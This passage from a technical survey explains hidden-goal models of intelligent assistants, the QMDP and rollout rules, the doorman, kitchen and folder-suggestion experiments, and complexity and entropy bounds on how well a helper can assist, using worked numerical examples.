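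Fern and colleagues present most of these restrictions as simplifications that others could lift. Strict turn-taking suits tasks such as filing documents or switching on appliances, and Fern and colleagues suggest splitting some parallel tasks into several sequences, each with its own helper. Natarajan, Tadepalli and Fern had already extended the model in 2007 to goals with subgoals. The need for a list of possible goals is harder to remove, because a helper can learn about states and actions by observing them but never observes a goal missing from its list. The designer therefore has to supply the list in advance.

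### From a move to an action

The helper repeats two steps. First, after the person takes action a in state s, the helper updates its belief as described earlier, multiplying the probability of each goal g by π(a | s, g) and rescaling. The helper's own actions don't change this belief, because they give no evidence about the person's goal. If the helper sees only that the state changed from s to s′, and not which action caused the change, it replaces π(a | s, g) with the probability of that change averaged over the person's possible actions, Σ_a π(a | s, g) T(s, g, a, s′).

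At the fork described earlier, with K = 1, a left turn raises the probability that the kitchen is the goal from 0.5 to 0.88. If a second fork gives the same choice, another left turn raises it to 0.98, while a right turn brings it back to 0.5.

To choose an action, the helper first solves M(g) for every goal. This gives Q_g(s, a′), the expected total reward of taking action a′ in state s and then helping in the best way, when both the person and the helper are working towards a known goal g. The helper then scores each action by its average over the belief,

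H(s, a′) = Σ_g P(g) Q_g(s, a′)

and takes the action with the highest score. This is the QMDP rule, which Anthony Cassandra had described for POMDPs in general in 1998. (Fern and colleagues call Q an expected cost in places, but their helper maximises it, so it has to be a negative cost.)

Suppose the helper can prepare the kitchen or the office for the person's arrival, and must decide immediately. Preparing the right room saves one unit of effort, and preparing the wrong one wastes three. If p is the probability that the person is going to the kitchen, preparing the kitchen scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, so it is worth doing when p is above 0.75. Before the fork, p is 0.5 and the score is −1. After a left turn, p is 0.88 and the score is 0.52, so the helper goes ahead. When the helper cannot wait for more information, the QMDP rule leads to the same decision as Horvitz's threshold.

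### Why the rule never asks

The results change if the helper can also wait before deciding, with no penalty, or ask the person where they are going, with a penalty of 0.2. To find Q_g for either action, the planner assumes that the goal is g and that the helper knows it. Waiting then scores 1, because the helper can prepare the right room at the next step and save the full unit. Asking scores 0.8, because the helper does the same but takes the penalty for a question it did not need.

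| Action | Q if the goal is the kitchen | Q if the goal is the office | QMDP score at p = 0.5 | Actual average if the person's moves reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the kitchen | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Ask, then prepare the right room | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** |

The helper waits. If the person is in a long corridor that leads to both rooms, the belief stays at 0.5 and the scores stay the same, so the helper keeps waiting until it is too late. It gains nothing, although a question would have been worth 0.8. Sutton and Barto explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that the method cannot produce a policy that acts to gain information, because it assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step. The method averages the value of a question over cases in which the helper already knows the answer, and since the question is worth nothing in each case,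 the average is also zero.

The score the rule gives a question does not depend on how informative the answer will be. Suppose that each round of waiting reduces the saving by 0.3 while a question causes no delay. Waiting now scores 0.7 and asking 0.8, so at even odds the helper asks. The scores would be the same, and the helper would still ask, if the person's answers were always unintelligible.

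The same assumption makes the helper too patient. It expects to be certain of the goal at the next step, so if waiting doesn't reduce the saving, it values waiting at 1. Preparing the kitchen now scores 4p − 3, which is less than 1 unless p is 1. The helper therefore waits even after two left turns, when preparing the kitchen is worth 0.93. If each round of waiting reduces the saving by w, the helper acts once p is above 1 − w/4. With w at 0.3, that threshold is 0.925, which is still higher than the 0.75 at which preparing the kitchen starts to score above 0.

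How much harm this does depends on how quickly the person reveals the goal. If every step is as informative as the turn at the fork and waiting has no penalty, the helper will soon be almost certain of the goal. The true value of waiting is then nearly 1, about 0.2 more than the value of asking. If the fork is the only informative step, waiting for the turn and then acting on it is worth 0.52, which is less than the 0.8 from asking. Fern and colleagues rely on the person's first moves to reveal the goal, but acknowledge that this will not always happen. None of their experiments gave the helper a question to ask. Sutton and Barto remark that QMDP can work surprisingly well.

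### Rollouts and shallow search

Solving an MDP for every goal takes time, and the helper should in principle do it again whenever its model of the person changes. Fern and colleagues suggest solving them all before the first episode and then using prioritized sweeping, a method that recalculates values first in the states where they have changed most. They also use two approximations that take less computation. One keeps the initial model of the person when calculating Q_g, even after the helper has learned more about the person.

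The other is a rollout. The program simulates the helper's action, followed by the person finishing the task alone according to π. It averages the cost over several runs and uses the result in place of Q_g. A rollout therefore allows for one helpful action and none afterwards, so its error is the opposite of QMDP's. In the example with two rooms, waiting scores zero because no help follows. The helper prepares a room whenever the belief is above 0.75, even if waiting would be free and the next step would reveal the person's goal. The helper never asks, because asking scores −0.2.

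The helper has to look ahead to take account of information. Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999, does this with a small number of simulated futures. For each action, the program draws a goal from the current belief, simulates the person's reply, and updates the belief as the helper would. It does this b times per action and repeats the process from each new belief, down to a depth of d. At the end of each branch, it uses one of the simpler rules to estimate the remaining value.

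Fern and colleagues expect a little search of this kind to be enough for a helper that can ask questions, but whether it is enough depends on the rule that scores the ends of the branches. In the corridor, searching one step ahead with rollouts at the ends gives asking a value of −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 and waiting a value of zero, so the helper asks. With QMDP at the ends, waiting still has a value of 1, because the estimate at the end of the branch again assumes that the goal is about to become clear. Searching deeper does not help, because every branch still ends with the same estimate. Fern and colleagues used rollouts in their experiments with search.

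### Learning how the person acts

The helper needs π to interpret the person's moves and to predict what they will do after it helps. It could estimate π by counting how often the person takes each action in each state with each goal. These counts are easy to collect because every episode ends at a goal state, which reveals the person's goal. But a new helper has hardly any counts. After a single trip to the gold, it would assign probability 1 to the action it saw in each cell and 0 to every other action. One unexpected step on the next trip would then rule out the gold, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

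The group therefore starts from the Boltzmann model π̂ described earlier, which gives every action some probability, and treats it as though it were a set of earlier observations. In technical terms, the prior over the person's action probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₀ · π̂(a | s, g). The constant α₀ sets how many imaginary observations the Boltzmann model is worth. If the person has been in state s with goal g a total of N times and has taken action a on n of them, the average of the updated distribution is

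π(a | s, g) = (α₀ · π̂(a | s, g) + n) / (α₀ + N)

Suppose that α₀ is 4 and that two routes to the gold are equally short, one starting to the left and the other to the right. The initial estimate for each is 0.5. If the player goes left on each of six trips, the estimate for going left rises to (2 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.8. With α₀ at 40, it would rise only to 0.57.

The helper can also use habits of this kind to recognise other goals. Suppose food and gold are equally likely goals, and a player who wants food goes right from the same cell with probability 0.88. If the helper initially assumes that a player who wants gold goes right with probability 0.5, a step to the right gives food a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.5) = 0.64. Once the helper has learned that this player usually goes left for gold, going right with probability only 0.2, the same step gives food a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.2)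 = 0.81.

The helper learns π in order to assist, not to copy it. Fern and colleagues compare it to a secretary, who learns the boss's habits without trying to take over the job. The helper may also have different abilities from the agent it helps. In the doorman game, a helper that imitated the player perfectly would still be unable to move through a door.

### Opening doors

Twelve computer science graduate students played the doorman game. In each trial, the program assigned a goal and chose at random whether to score actions using QMDP with the initial model of the person or rollouts with the learned model. The helper acted after each of the player's moves.

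The group measured how many actions the helper saved the person. They did not have anyone play without help, because such data is expensive to collect, and instead compared each trial with the shortest possible solution without help. People who play alone may take longer than that, so the comparison probably understates the savings. The kitchen game, described below, used the same measure:

| Game | Rule | Fewest actions possible without help | Actions with the helper | Average saving |
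|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | Rollouts, learned model | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman | QMDP, initial model | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen | Rollouts, initial model | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen | QMDP, initial model | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

According to Fern and colleagues, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, while a helper that knew the goal from the start would have saved 78%. The saving cannot reach 100% because the player has to open the first door. With rollouts, the helper therefore achieved about 70% of the possible saving.

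Only the 2006 paper by Fern and colleagues reports savings for individual players, which range from 46% to 63% with rollouts. Rollouts saved more than QMDP for nine of the twelve players. The journal article suggests this may be because the rollouts used the updated model of the person, so the comparison does not show which rule is better in itself. Some players kept to a favourite route whatever the helper did, while others went through whichever useful door was open. Players said in a survey afterwards that they liked being able to take a longer route without losing the helper's support. The helper still saved them about half of the actions on such routes.

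The results of the doorman game show that the helper can infer where people are going from a few moves. The game does not test whether the helper can tell when to leave people alone, because opening a wrong door carries no extra penalty and the best policy is simply to open the door that the player is most likely to use next.

### Fetching ingredients

Unwanted help does create extra work for the player in the kitchen game. The player prepares one of eight dishes. The ingredients are on two shelves of three, behind doors, and only one door can be open at a time. A recipe fixes only some of the order. For example, the player can fetch the ingredients in any order but must mix them before heating them. The helper can open doors, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake. It cannot return ingredients to the shelf, so if it fetches the wrong one, the player has to put it back. It also cannot pour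 ingredients into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible. The helper can take several actions in a row, and the player's turn comes when the helper chooses to do nothing.

Twelve computer science students played this game too. The first version, from 2006, had seven recipes and saved people about 40% of their actions with either rule. Fern and colleagues explained that the savings were low because most of the recipes shared ingredients, so the player's first choices revealed little about the dish, and because the penalty for a wrong ingredient made the helper act less often. The 2007 version saved 64% with rollouts and 54% with QMDP. It had an extra recipe, its state recorded where each ingredient was, and the calculation of Q_g for the QMDP rule no longer ignored the helper's later actions.

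Both rules used the initial model of the person in this game, so the ten-point gap comes from the rules themselves. With rollouts, the helper acted more readily, while with QMDP it waited until one dish was much more probable than the rest. Fern and colleagues wrote in 2007 that they were still trying to understand why. A likely reason is that the rules treat waiting differently. QMDP assumes that the helper will know the dish for certain at the next step, so it assigns little loss to waiting, but in a rollout the helper has only one chance to help. Rollouts probably did better here because a wrong ingredient is easy to put back. If mistakes were more serious, and people soon revealed the dish, QMDP's tendency to wait could be an advantage.

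The group also tested whether looking further ahead would help. They used simulated players who followed the policies learned from the students, and put rollouts at the ends of the search:

| Search | Doorman: saving | Doorman: seconds per action | Kitchen: saving | Kitchen: seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rollouts only) | 54.3% | 0.03 | 63.8% | 0.01 |
| Depth 2, one sample | 58.8% | 0.10 | 62.8% | 0.05 |
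| Depth 2, two samples | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.19 |
| Depth 3, one sample | 60.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.17 |
| Depth 3, two samples | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 1.00 |

In the doorman game, the deepest search saved eight percentage points more than rollouts alone but took over 80 times as long. In the kitchen game, search made no significant difference. The conditions favoured search, because the program planned with exactly the policy that the simulated players followed. With real people, the program's model of the player would be partly wrong, and a search that relies on it for several steps could lose some of its advantage. Search should help most when the program can ask about the goal, but neither game allowed this.

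### Suggesting folders

The journal article's more realistic test is finding the right folder when opening or saving a file. Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich had already built a folder predictor in 2006 for TaskTracer, a program that tracks what people are working on. When someone opens or saves a file, the predictor takes them to the folder it ranks first and offers two more as shortcuts. The person needs no clicks if the first folder is right and one click if either shortcut is right. Otherwise they click through the folders themselves.

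The predictor learned from past requests which three folders would keep the expected number of clicks low. It did not change its suggestions if the person ignored all three and began looking elsewhere. It suggested only folders the person had used before and the folders that contained them.

Fern and colleagues treat the target folder as the hidden goal. Each click is then evidence, and the helper makes new suggestions after every one. Ignoring a suggestion is evidence too, because a person who wanted that folder would probably have accepted it. To allow for folders that the person has never used, the helper starts each request with a mixture of two distributions:

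P(f) = μ₀ P₀(f) + (1 − μ₀) P_l(f)

P₀ is the original predictor's distribution, P_l gives all folders the same probability, and μ₀ is the share of past requests that went to a folder the person had used before. With 226 folders and μ₀ at 0.9, every folder starts with a probability of at least 0.1/226, or about 0.04%. That is too low to put an unused folder among the first three suggestions. But if the person clicks towards a part of the hierarchy where they have never worked, the probability of the folders they have used falls, and unused ones nearby can become the best suggestions.

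The group tested this on a record of 810 requests to open or save a file, and counted the average number of clicks per request:

| Folders considered | One set of suggestions | New suggestions after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Only those used before, and the folders containing them | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All 226 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The original predictor is at the top left and the full HGMDP helper at the bottom right. New suggestions alone saved 0.03 clicks per request, considering all folders saved 0.05, and the two together saved 0.14. This fits the explanation above, since a helper can discover an unfamiliar target only if it considers that target and revises its suggestions. The combined saving is about 10%, or 112 clicks over the whole record. Bao and colleagues had achieved a much larger improvement over the standard Windows dialog box, which needed 2.6 clicks.

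The requests came from real computer use, but the clicks came from a simulated user, who accepted any suggestion that shortened the route to the target and otherwise took the shortest route. Real people sometimes overlook a suggestion or forget where a folder is, and the helper would then draw the wrong conclusion from their clicks. The click count also ignores the effort of reading new suggestions after every click. If someone spends half a second reading each new list, saving 0.1 clicks may not be worth the time.

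Fern and colleagues acknowledge that simpler programs made for each task could have handled all three tests. They value the HGMDP because one method covers opening doors, cooking and finding folders, with only the task description changing.

### The contrast with COACH

In 2006, Fern and colleagues fairly summarized how their model differed from the COACH group's. The COACH model assumed that the goal was known and the state of the world was uncertain, while theirs assumed the reverse.

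The journal article describes COACH less accurately. It lists the person's responsiveness as the only hidden variable, but hand position and water flow are also uncertain in Boger and colleagues' model. It also says COACH had 1,280 states, compared with 2 × 10⁸ for the folder predictor, and concludes that COACH was small enough to solve exactly. But both versions of the 2005 model had tens of millions of states, and the COACH group could solve the POMDP only approximately. The figure for the folder predictor also seems wrong. A state consists of the current folder, a first suggestion and an unordered pair of other suggestions, and the article's formula for this gives about 1.3 billion states.

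Size is therefore a weak reason for using simple rules in one case and a POMDP planner in the other. Fern and colleagues also give a better reason: their model keeps changing. The COACH group could plan for nearly two days because the response probabilities stayed the same afterwards. The HGMDP helper revises π after every episode, so it has a new problem to solve before the person's next task and needs a rule that takes a fraction of a second. The experiments cannot show how far such a rule falls short of the best possible help, because nobody could compute what that help would be. In 2010 Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved limits on that shortfall for a restricted class of these problems.

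## 2010 to 2014: how hard optimal help is, and when a simple rule is nearly as good

In 2010 Fern and Tadepalli asked whether there was likely to be a fast way to compute the best possible help, and how much reward a simple rule loses compared with that help. They believed theirs was the first formal study of how hard optimal assistance is to compute. The 2014 journal article by Fern and colleagues includes the same theorems.

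### Three levels of difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the problem's description. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. The standard example is the task of setting each variable in a formula to true or false so that every clause, such as (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), is true. Forty variables allow about a trillion combinations, but a computer can check any one of them quickly.

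PSPACE limits memory instead of time. It contains all of NP, because a program can try one combination after another and reuse the same memory. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists for either NP or PSPACE.

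The standard PSPACE-complete problem can be described as a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula. The second player wins if every clause ends up true, and the task is to decide whether the second player can always win. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the first player might do. If the first player sets 20 variables, there are about a million ways to set them, so the strategy can be too long to write down and check. In logical notation, the problem is a quantified Boolean formula, such as ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ ∃x₄ followed by the clauses. The first player sets the variables marked ∀ ("for all") and the second sets those marked ∃ ("there exists").

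### Turning a formula into a helping problem

Fern and Tadepalli's first theorem is about deciding whether any helper policy can reach a given target reward on average, for a given HGMDP and horizon. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic, meaning each action has only one possible result. Michael Littman had shown in 1996 that the same problem is only NP-complete for deterministic POMDPs. The two results are consistent, even though an HGMDP is a kind of POMDP, because the person may still act at random. The person becomes part of the environment when the HGMDP is converted to a POMDP, so that POMDP need not be deterministic.

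The question is in PSPACE because every HGMDP translates into a POMDP of similar size. To show that it is as hard as anything in PSPACE, Fern and Tadepalli turn any quantified formula into a helping problem:

1. Each clause is a possible goal. The person picks one at random and keeps it hidden.
2. The person and the helper set the variables in order. The person sets the ∀ variables by tossing a coin, and the helper sets the ∃ variables.
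3. The helper earns 1 if the person's clause is true at the end, and 0 otherwise.

The helper doesn't know which clause determines the reward, so it can guarantee the reward only by making every clause true for every outcome of the coin flips. It can therefore achieve an expected reward of 1 exactly when the formula is true.

Suppose the clauses are (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂). If the person sets x₁ first, the helper gives x₂ the opposite value, and both clauses are true. If the helper has to set x₂ first and makes it true, the first clause is true, but the second is true only if the coin makes x₁ false. The average reward is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With many variables, each of the helper's choices has to account for every clause and every later toss.

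The problem is hard because the helper learns so little about the goal. The coin tosses are the same whichever clause the person has picked. The state shows whether that clause is true yet, but once it is, the helper has nothing left to do. Until then, the helper knows only that the goal is one of the clauses still false, and it has to try to make those true anyway. Fern and colleagues call such problems "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, in which people's actions usually reveal something about their goals in time for the helper to use it. They therefore looked for a restricted model with better guarantees.

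### The helper action MDP

The helper action MDP (HAMDP) rules out three complications that a general HGMDP allows. People may act so badly on their own that their actions reveal little about the goal, they may fail to use help that would benefit them, and the helper may leave them worse off than they would be alone.

For every action aᵢ that the person can take, the helper has an action hᵢ that offers it in advance, such as opening a door before the person reaches it. For each state s and goal g, Π(s, g) is the set of actions that the person considers good ways to reach g without help. If the offered action is in this set, the person takes it, and the reward is 1. Otherwise, the person takes an action drawn from a fixed distribution P(s, g) over the set, and the reward is 0. The offer has no other effect, because the next state of the world depends only on what the person does.

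The model contains no other rewards. The helper has no option to do nothing, and doesn't need one because a rejected offer carries no penalty. The rewards need not all be 1. If some offers save more effort than others, Fern and colleagues' main bound still holds if it is multiplied by the largest possible saving.

A helper that knew the goal could make an acceptable offer every time and earn m points in m rounds. Any other helper's regret, the reward it loses by comparison, is therefore the number of offers the person rejects.

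Computing the best policy remains PSPACE-complete if the world is random. The proof uses the same translation, except that the coin tosses are now random events in the world. The person accepts every offer but the last, which they accept only if the hidden clause is true. In these problems, even a careless helper loses at most one point, and it is hard to decide whether the helper can always avoid that loss. The theorem therefore does not rule out a simple rule that is fast and nearly optimal.

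### Each rejection halves the possibilities

Fern and Tadepalli found such a rule. The helper keeps a set C of the goals that are still possible, given everything the person has done. For each action, it adds up the initial probabilities of the goals in C for which that action is acceptable, and offers the action with the largest total. Fern and colleagues call this the coarsened posterior heuristic, because it uses evidence only to rule goals out, not to judge how likely the remaining goals are.

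The rule is closely related to QMDP. In a HAMDP, a helper that knows the goal gets every later offer accepted, so two offers differ only in whether the person accepts them now. The QMDP rule therefore offers the action the person is most likely to accept according to the full belief. The coarsened rule does the same, but uses the initial probabilities of the goals in C instead of the full belief.

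To see why the coarsened rule works, let I(X) be the initial probability of a set of goals X. Suppose the helper offers action a, but the person rejects it and takes action b.

1. Let A be the goals in C for which a is acceptable. The person's goal is not in A, or they would have accepted.
2. Let B be the goals in C for which b is acceptable. The person took b, so their goal is in B. The goals that remain possible, C′, are therefore in B but not in A.
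3. The helper preferred a to b, so I(A) ≥ I(B), and I(B) ≥ I(C′).
4. A and C′ are separate parts of C, so I(A) + I(C′) ≤ I(C). Since I(C′) is no larger than I(A), it is at most half of I(C).

(Fern and Tadepalli reach step 4 by considering two cases, but the result is the same.)

Each rejection thus removes at least half of the remaining initial probability, and acceptances can only remove more. After n rejections, C has an initial probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is always in C, so I(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ, which means that

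n ≤ log₂(1/I(g))

Averaging over the goals gives a bound on the expected regret:

expected regret ≤ Σ_g I(g) log₂(1/I(g)) = H(I)

H(I) is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

If someone is looking for one of eight equally likely folders, each has a probability of 1/8, and they will reject at most log₂ 8 = 3 offers. If there are four folders with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, they will reject at most 1, 2, 3 and 3 offers respectively. The average is then at most

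1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75

The bound does not depend on the length of the task. With eight possible goals and 100 offers, the person accepts at least 97. But if the task takes only three clicks, a limit of three rejections guarantees nothing. The bound is useful when a task has many more steps than the goal has bits of uncertainty.

Fern and Tadepalli consider entropy a satisfying limit because a person who communicated the goal as efficiently as possible would have to convey that much information. In a HAMDP, people convey it just by doing the task.

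### The gap between the bounds

No helper can do much better in every HAMDP. Suppose the eight folders are three clicks deep, with two choices at each click. At every click the target is equally likely to lie either way, so any offer has an even chance of rejection, and the expected number of rejections is 1.5 whatever the helper does. In general, any helper has an expected regret of log₂|G|/2 in a tree of this kind with |G| goals. This is half the upper bound for equally likely goals. Fern and Tadepalli left the gap between the two bounds as an open problem, and Fern and colleagues still listed it as open in 2014.

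Earlier work on machine learning closes the gap when the person always has two possible moves and only one is acceptable. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, studied a learner that predicts a series of yes-or-no labels and sees the correct label after each prediction. They proved that the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most half the entropy. A helper in the two-move case is in the same position as this learner, so the bound applies to it too.

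Their proof compares the chance of a mistake with the information that the answer supplies. If the more likely move has probability p, offering it leads to a rejection with probability 1 − p. Seeing the person's move supplies, on average, this many bits of information about the goal:

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The chance of rejection is at most h(p)/2. For example, if p is 0.75, the chance is 0.25 and h(p)/2 is 0.41. The person's moves cannot supply more information about the goal than the helper lacked at the start, so the expected number of rejections is at most H(I)/2. For the eight folders this is 1.5, which equals the lower bound.

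The chance of rejection is also at most half the information when the person has more than two moves. The gap therefore closes for anyone with only one acceptable action in each situation, but it remains for people with several, because the helper's offer can then change what they do next.

### If the initial probabilities are wrong

So far the helper has known how likely each goal is. If it uses other probabilities I′ instead, the halving argument applies to I′, and someone with goal g rejects at most log₂(1/I′(g)) offers. The bound on expected regret becomes

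H(I) + KL(I ‖ I′), where KL(I ‖ I′) = Σ_g I(g) log₂(I(g)/I′(g))

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when I′ is correct and grows as it becomes less accurate. Haussler and colleagues had found a penalty of the same form for their learner. The table shows its effect when the true probabilities of four folders are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8:

| Probabilities the helper uses | Most rejections for each folder | Bound on the average |
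|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 (correct) | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.75 |
| 1/4 for each folder | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 (reversed) | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2.625 |

A helper that knows nothing about a person's habits can treat all goals as equally likely, and the person will then reject at most log₂|G| offers. For the 226 folders in the TaskTracer test, the limit would be seven.

Knowing a person's habits lowers the average number of rejections but can raise the maximum. Suppose someone uses one of the 226 folders 90% of the time and splits the remaining uses evenly among the others. If the helper has the correct probabilities, the average is at most 1.25 rejections, but the limit for a rarely used folder is 11. If the helper wrongly gives a goal a probability of zero, there is no limit on rejections for a person with that goal.

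### How much choice the person has

The coarsened rule is exactly optimal for people who have only one acceptable action for each state and goal. The rule chooses the offer the person is most likely to accept, without considering later offers. Ignoring later offers would normally be a weakness, but these people do the same thing whatever the helper offers, so an offer cannot affect where they go or what the helper learns.

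A helper might instead minimize the worst-case number of rejections. If the world is also deterministic, each goal has a single path, and together the paths form a tree. Fern and Tadepalli show that the smallest possible worst case equals the rank of this tree. The end of each path has rank 0. Any other point has the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two or more branches share that rank.

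The helper should always offer the branch with the highest rank, r. If only one branch has that rank, a person who rejects it enters a branch of rank r − 1 or less, so the total number of rejections is still at most r. If two branches have rank r, the person may take the one the helper did not offer, which makes the total r + 1.

The tree of eight folders has rank 3. The four unequal folders can form a tree of rank 1. Suppose the first click opens either folder A (probability 1/2) or a subfolder, the second opens either B (1/4) or another subfolder, and the third opens C or D (1/8 each). The two options at every click are equally likely, so the coarsened rule permits either offer:

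| What the helper offers | Rejections for A, B, C, D | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.875 | 3 |
| The subfolder twice, then C | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.875 | 1 |

Both policies have an average equal to half the entropy, but their worst cases are very different. Computing the rank and the policy that achieves it takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so the problem is in P.

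People often have several equally good actions. In the doorman game, two doors may lead to the same goal by equally short routes, and opening one of them can steer the player. In a workshop version of the 2010 paper, Fern and Tadepalli give an example in which a good first door limits the player to one rejection, while another can lead to two.

If people have up to k acceptable actions, for any fixed k of at least 2, minimising the worst case in a deterministic world is NP-complete. Part of the proof uses the regret bound to show that the best policy is short enough to check in polynomial time. A policy must specify an offer for everything the person might do, which could make it very large, but the best policy leads to at most log₂|G| rejections. For a given goal, it branches only when the person rejects an offer, into at most k branches. The total number of branches is therefore at most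 |G| to the power 1 + log₂ k, or 64 for eight goals and k = 2.

Fern and Tadepalli show that the problem is also at least as hard as any in NP by again turning the clauses of a formula, here an ordinary one, into goals. The helper sets all the variables, and the person rejects only the last setting, and only if the clause that is their goal is false. The helper can guarantee no rejections exactly when some combination of settings makes every clause true.

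| Model | World | Acceptable actions | Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGMDP | Deterministic | No restriction | Highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| HAMDP | Random | No restriction | Highest expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| HAMDP | Deterministic | At most k | Lowest worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| HAMDP | Deterministic | At most k | Lowest expected regret | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
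| HAMDP | Deterministic | One | Lowest worst-case regret | In P |

Fern and Tadepalli conjecture that the fourth problem is also in NP, which would make it NP-complete.

### Slips, habits and overlooked offers

The entropy bound allows for wrong initial probabilities but not for mistakes by the person. If the person takes one action outside Π(s, g), the helper removes their true goal from C and never restores it. From then on it makes offers for other goals, and the person may reject all of them. If each step has a 2% chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 steps is 33%. The helper may eventually rule out every goal, and the rule then gives all actions a score of zero.

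Rejecting an acceptable offer has the same effect. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the gold, one starting upwards and the other to the right. The helper opens the door on the right, but the player always goes up. Because the HAMDP assumes that people accept any acceptable offer, the helper concludes that the player does not want the gold. Fern and colleagues classify the doorman game as a HAMDP, but the players who kept to a favourite route or took a longer one did not fit the model. The model could represent a player with a fixed path by listing only that path as acceptable, but the helper would have to know the habit in advance.

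A helper that uses the full belief can recover from such errors. Suppose the player is equally likely to want gold or food. A player who wants gold goes through the open door 95% of the time and otherwise goes up, while a player who wants food always goes up. If the player goes up, the probability of gold falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. If the next move is 19 times as likely for someone who wants gold, the probability rises to 0.49. But the halving proof no longer works, because a rejection now makes goals less likely without removing them.

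The coarsened rule cannot use the Boltzmann model of the person unchanged, because under that model no action rules out a goal, so the helper would never learn from what the person did. Fern and Tadepalli suggest that their analysis explains some of the earlier experimental success, but the entropy bound does not directly apply to those experiments, in which the helper used a full belief. They had no similar guarantee for general HGMDPs.

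The assumption that people can ignore an offer at no cost is also doubtful. Fern and colleagues write that a wrong door or shortcut does not increase the "(physical) cost" to the person, which leaves out the attention it takes to consider an offer. Fern and Tadepalli name Microsoft's paperclip among the assistants that fit the HAMDP, but in the Lumière study, wrong advice took up Excel users' attention and changed what they did next.

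If a rejected offer has a penalty of c but people otherwise behave as the model assumes, the bound on regret becomes (1 + c)H(I), since each rejection forfeits the reward of 1 and incurs the penalty. But regret compares the helper with one that knows the goal, so a helper with limited regret can still be worse than no helper. With eight folders, three clicks and a penalty of 2, each offer has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. Over three clicks, the person is 1.5 points worse off on average than without a helper. The helper would need the option of doing nothing, and it should make an offer only when the probability of acceptance is above two thirds, as in Horvitz's calculation.

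The guarantees also depend on the person being competent. Fern and Tadepalli say their results cover only unobtrusive help for a competent person, and that they hope to extend them to people who act irrationally. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes a model for that case, in which the person's reward function and biases are both hidden from the helper. The helper gives advice, which the person can ignore. A rejection may mean that the advice was wrong for the person's goal or that a bias led them to reject good advice, so the helper cannot safely use it to rule out a goal.

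## 2007 to 2015: richer goals, computer-game partners and shared control of robots

Fern and Tadepalli obtained their guarantees by restricting the hidden-goal model, but most other work on hidden goals before 2016 relaxed its assumptions. The original model had a flat list of goals, a small world and two parties who took turns. It suited tasks involving folders and kitchen shelves, but not a fast computer game or a robot arm.

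### Goals made of smaller goals

A researcher who submits a paper to a conference writes the text, runs experiments, compiles the results and hands everything in. The steps are the same for the next conference, but a helper with a flat list of goals keeps separate action probabilities for each one and has to learn the second from scratch. Natarajan, Tadepalli and Fern (2008), in *Exploiting prior knowledge in Intelligent Assistants*, describe a helper that knows about such structure in advance. It represents the person's behaviour as a hierarchy of tasks with parameters, such as this one for a game of gathering resources and fighting enemies:

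| Task | Smaller tasks | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gather resource R | Collect R; deposit R in store S | S and R are of the same type |
| Attack enemy E | Kill dragon D; destroy E's camp | D and E are of the same type |
| Collect R | Go to location L; pick up R | L is where R is |
| Deposit R in S | Go to location L; drop off R | L is where S is |

When a player gathering wood picks some up, the helper can work out that they will go to the wood store next, and can open the doors on the way before the player moves.

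The parameters also let the helper carry what it learns from one goal to another. Suppose that each resource lies in two equally distant piles, and that a player has fetched wood six times, always from the safer pile, which is farther from the enemy. If the helper's initial estimate of 0.5 counts as four observations, as in the earlier example, its estimate that the player will choose the safer pile rises to 0.8. A relational model can store this habit as a preference for safer piles, so it would start from 0.8 on the player's first trip for gold, while a flat model would start again from 0.5. A relational model can also include outside influences, such as a deadline that affects whether the researcher runs experiments or writes.

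Natarajan and colleagues convert the hierarchy into a dynamic Bayesian network, infer the person's goals from their actions, and choose the helper's action with rollouts. They compared four models on simulated users in two toy domains. The model with both hierarchy and relations gave the most useful help, followed by the models with only one of the two, and then the flat model. This result holds when the helper's prior knowledge matches how the user behaves, and the experiments did not measure how much a wrong hierarchy would hurt. The method creates a separate copy of the network's variables for each combination of objects, which takes a lot of computation when there are many objects.

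### People who are still looking

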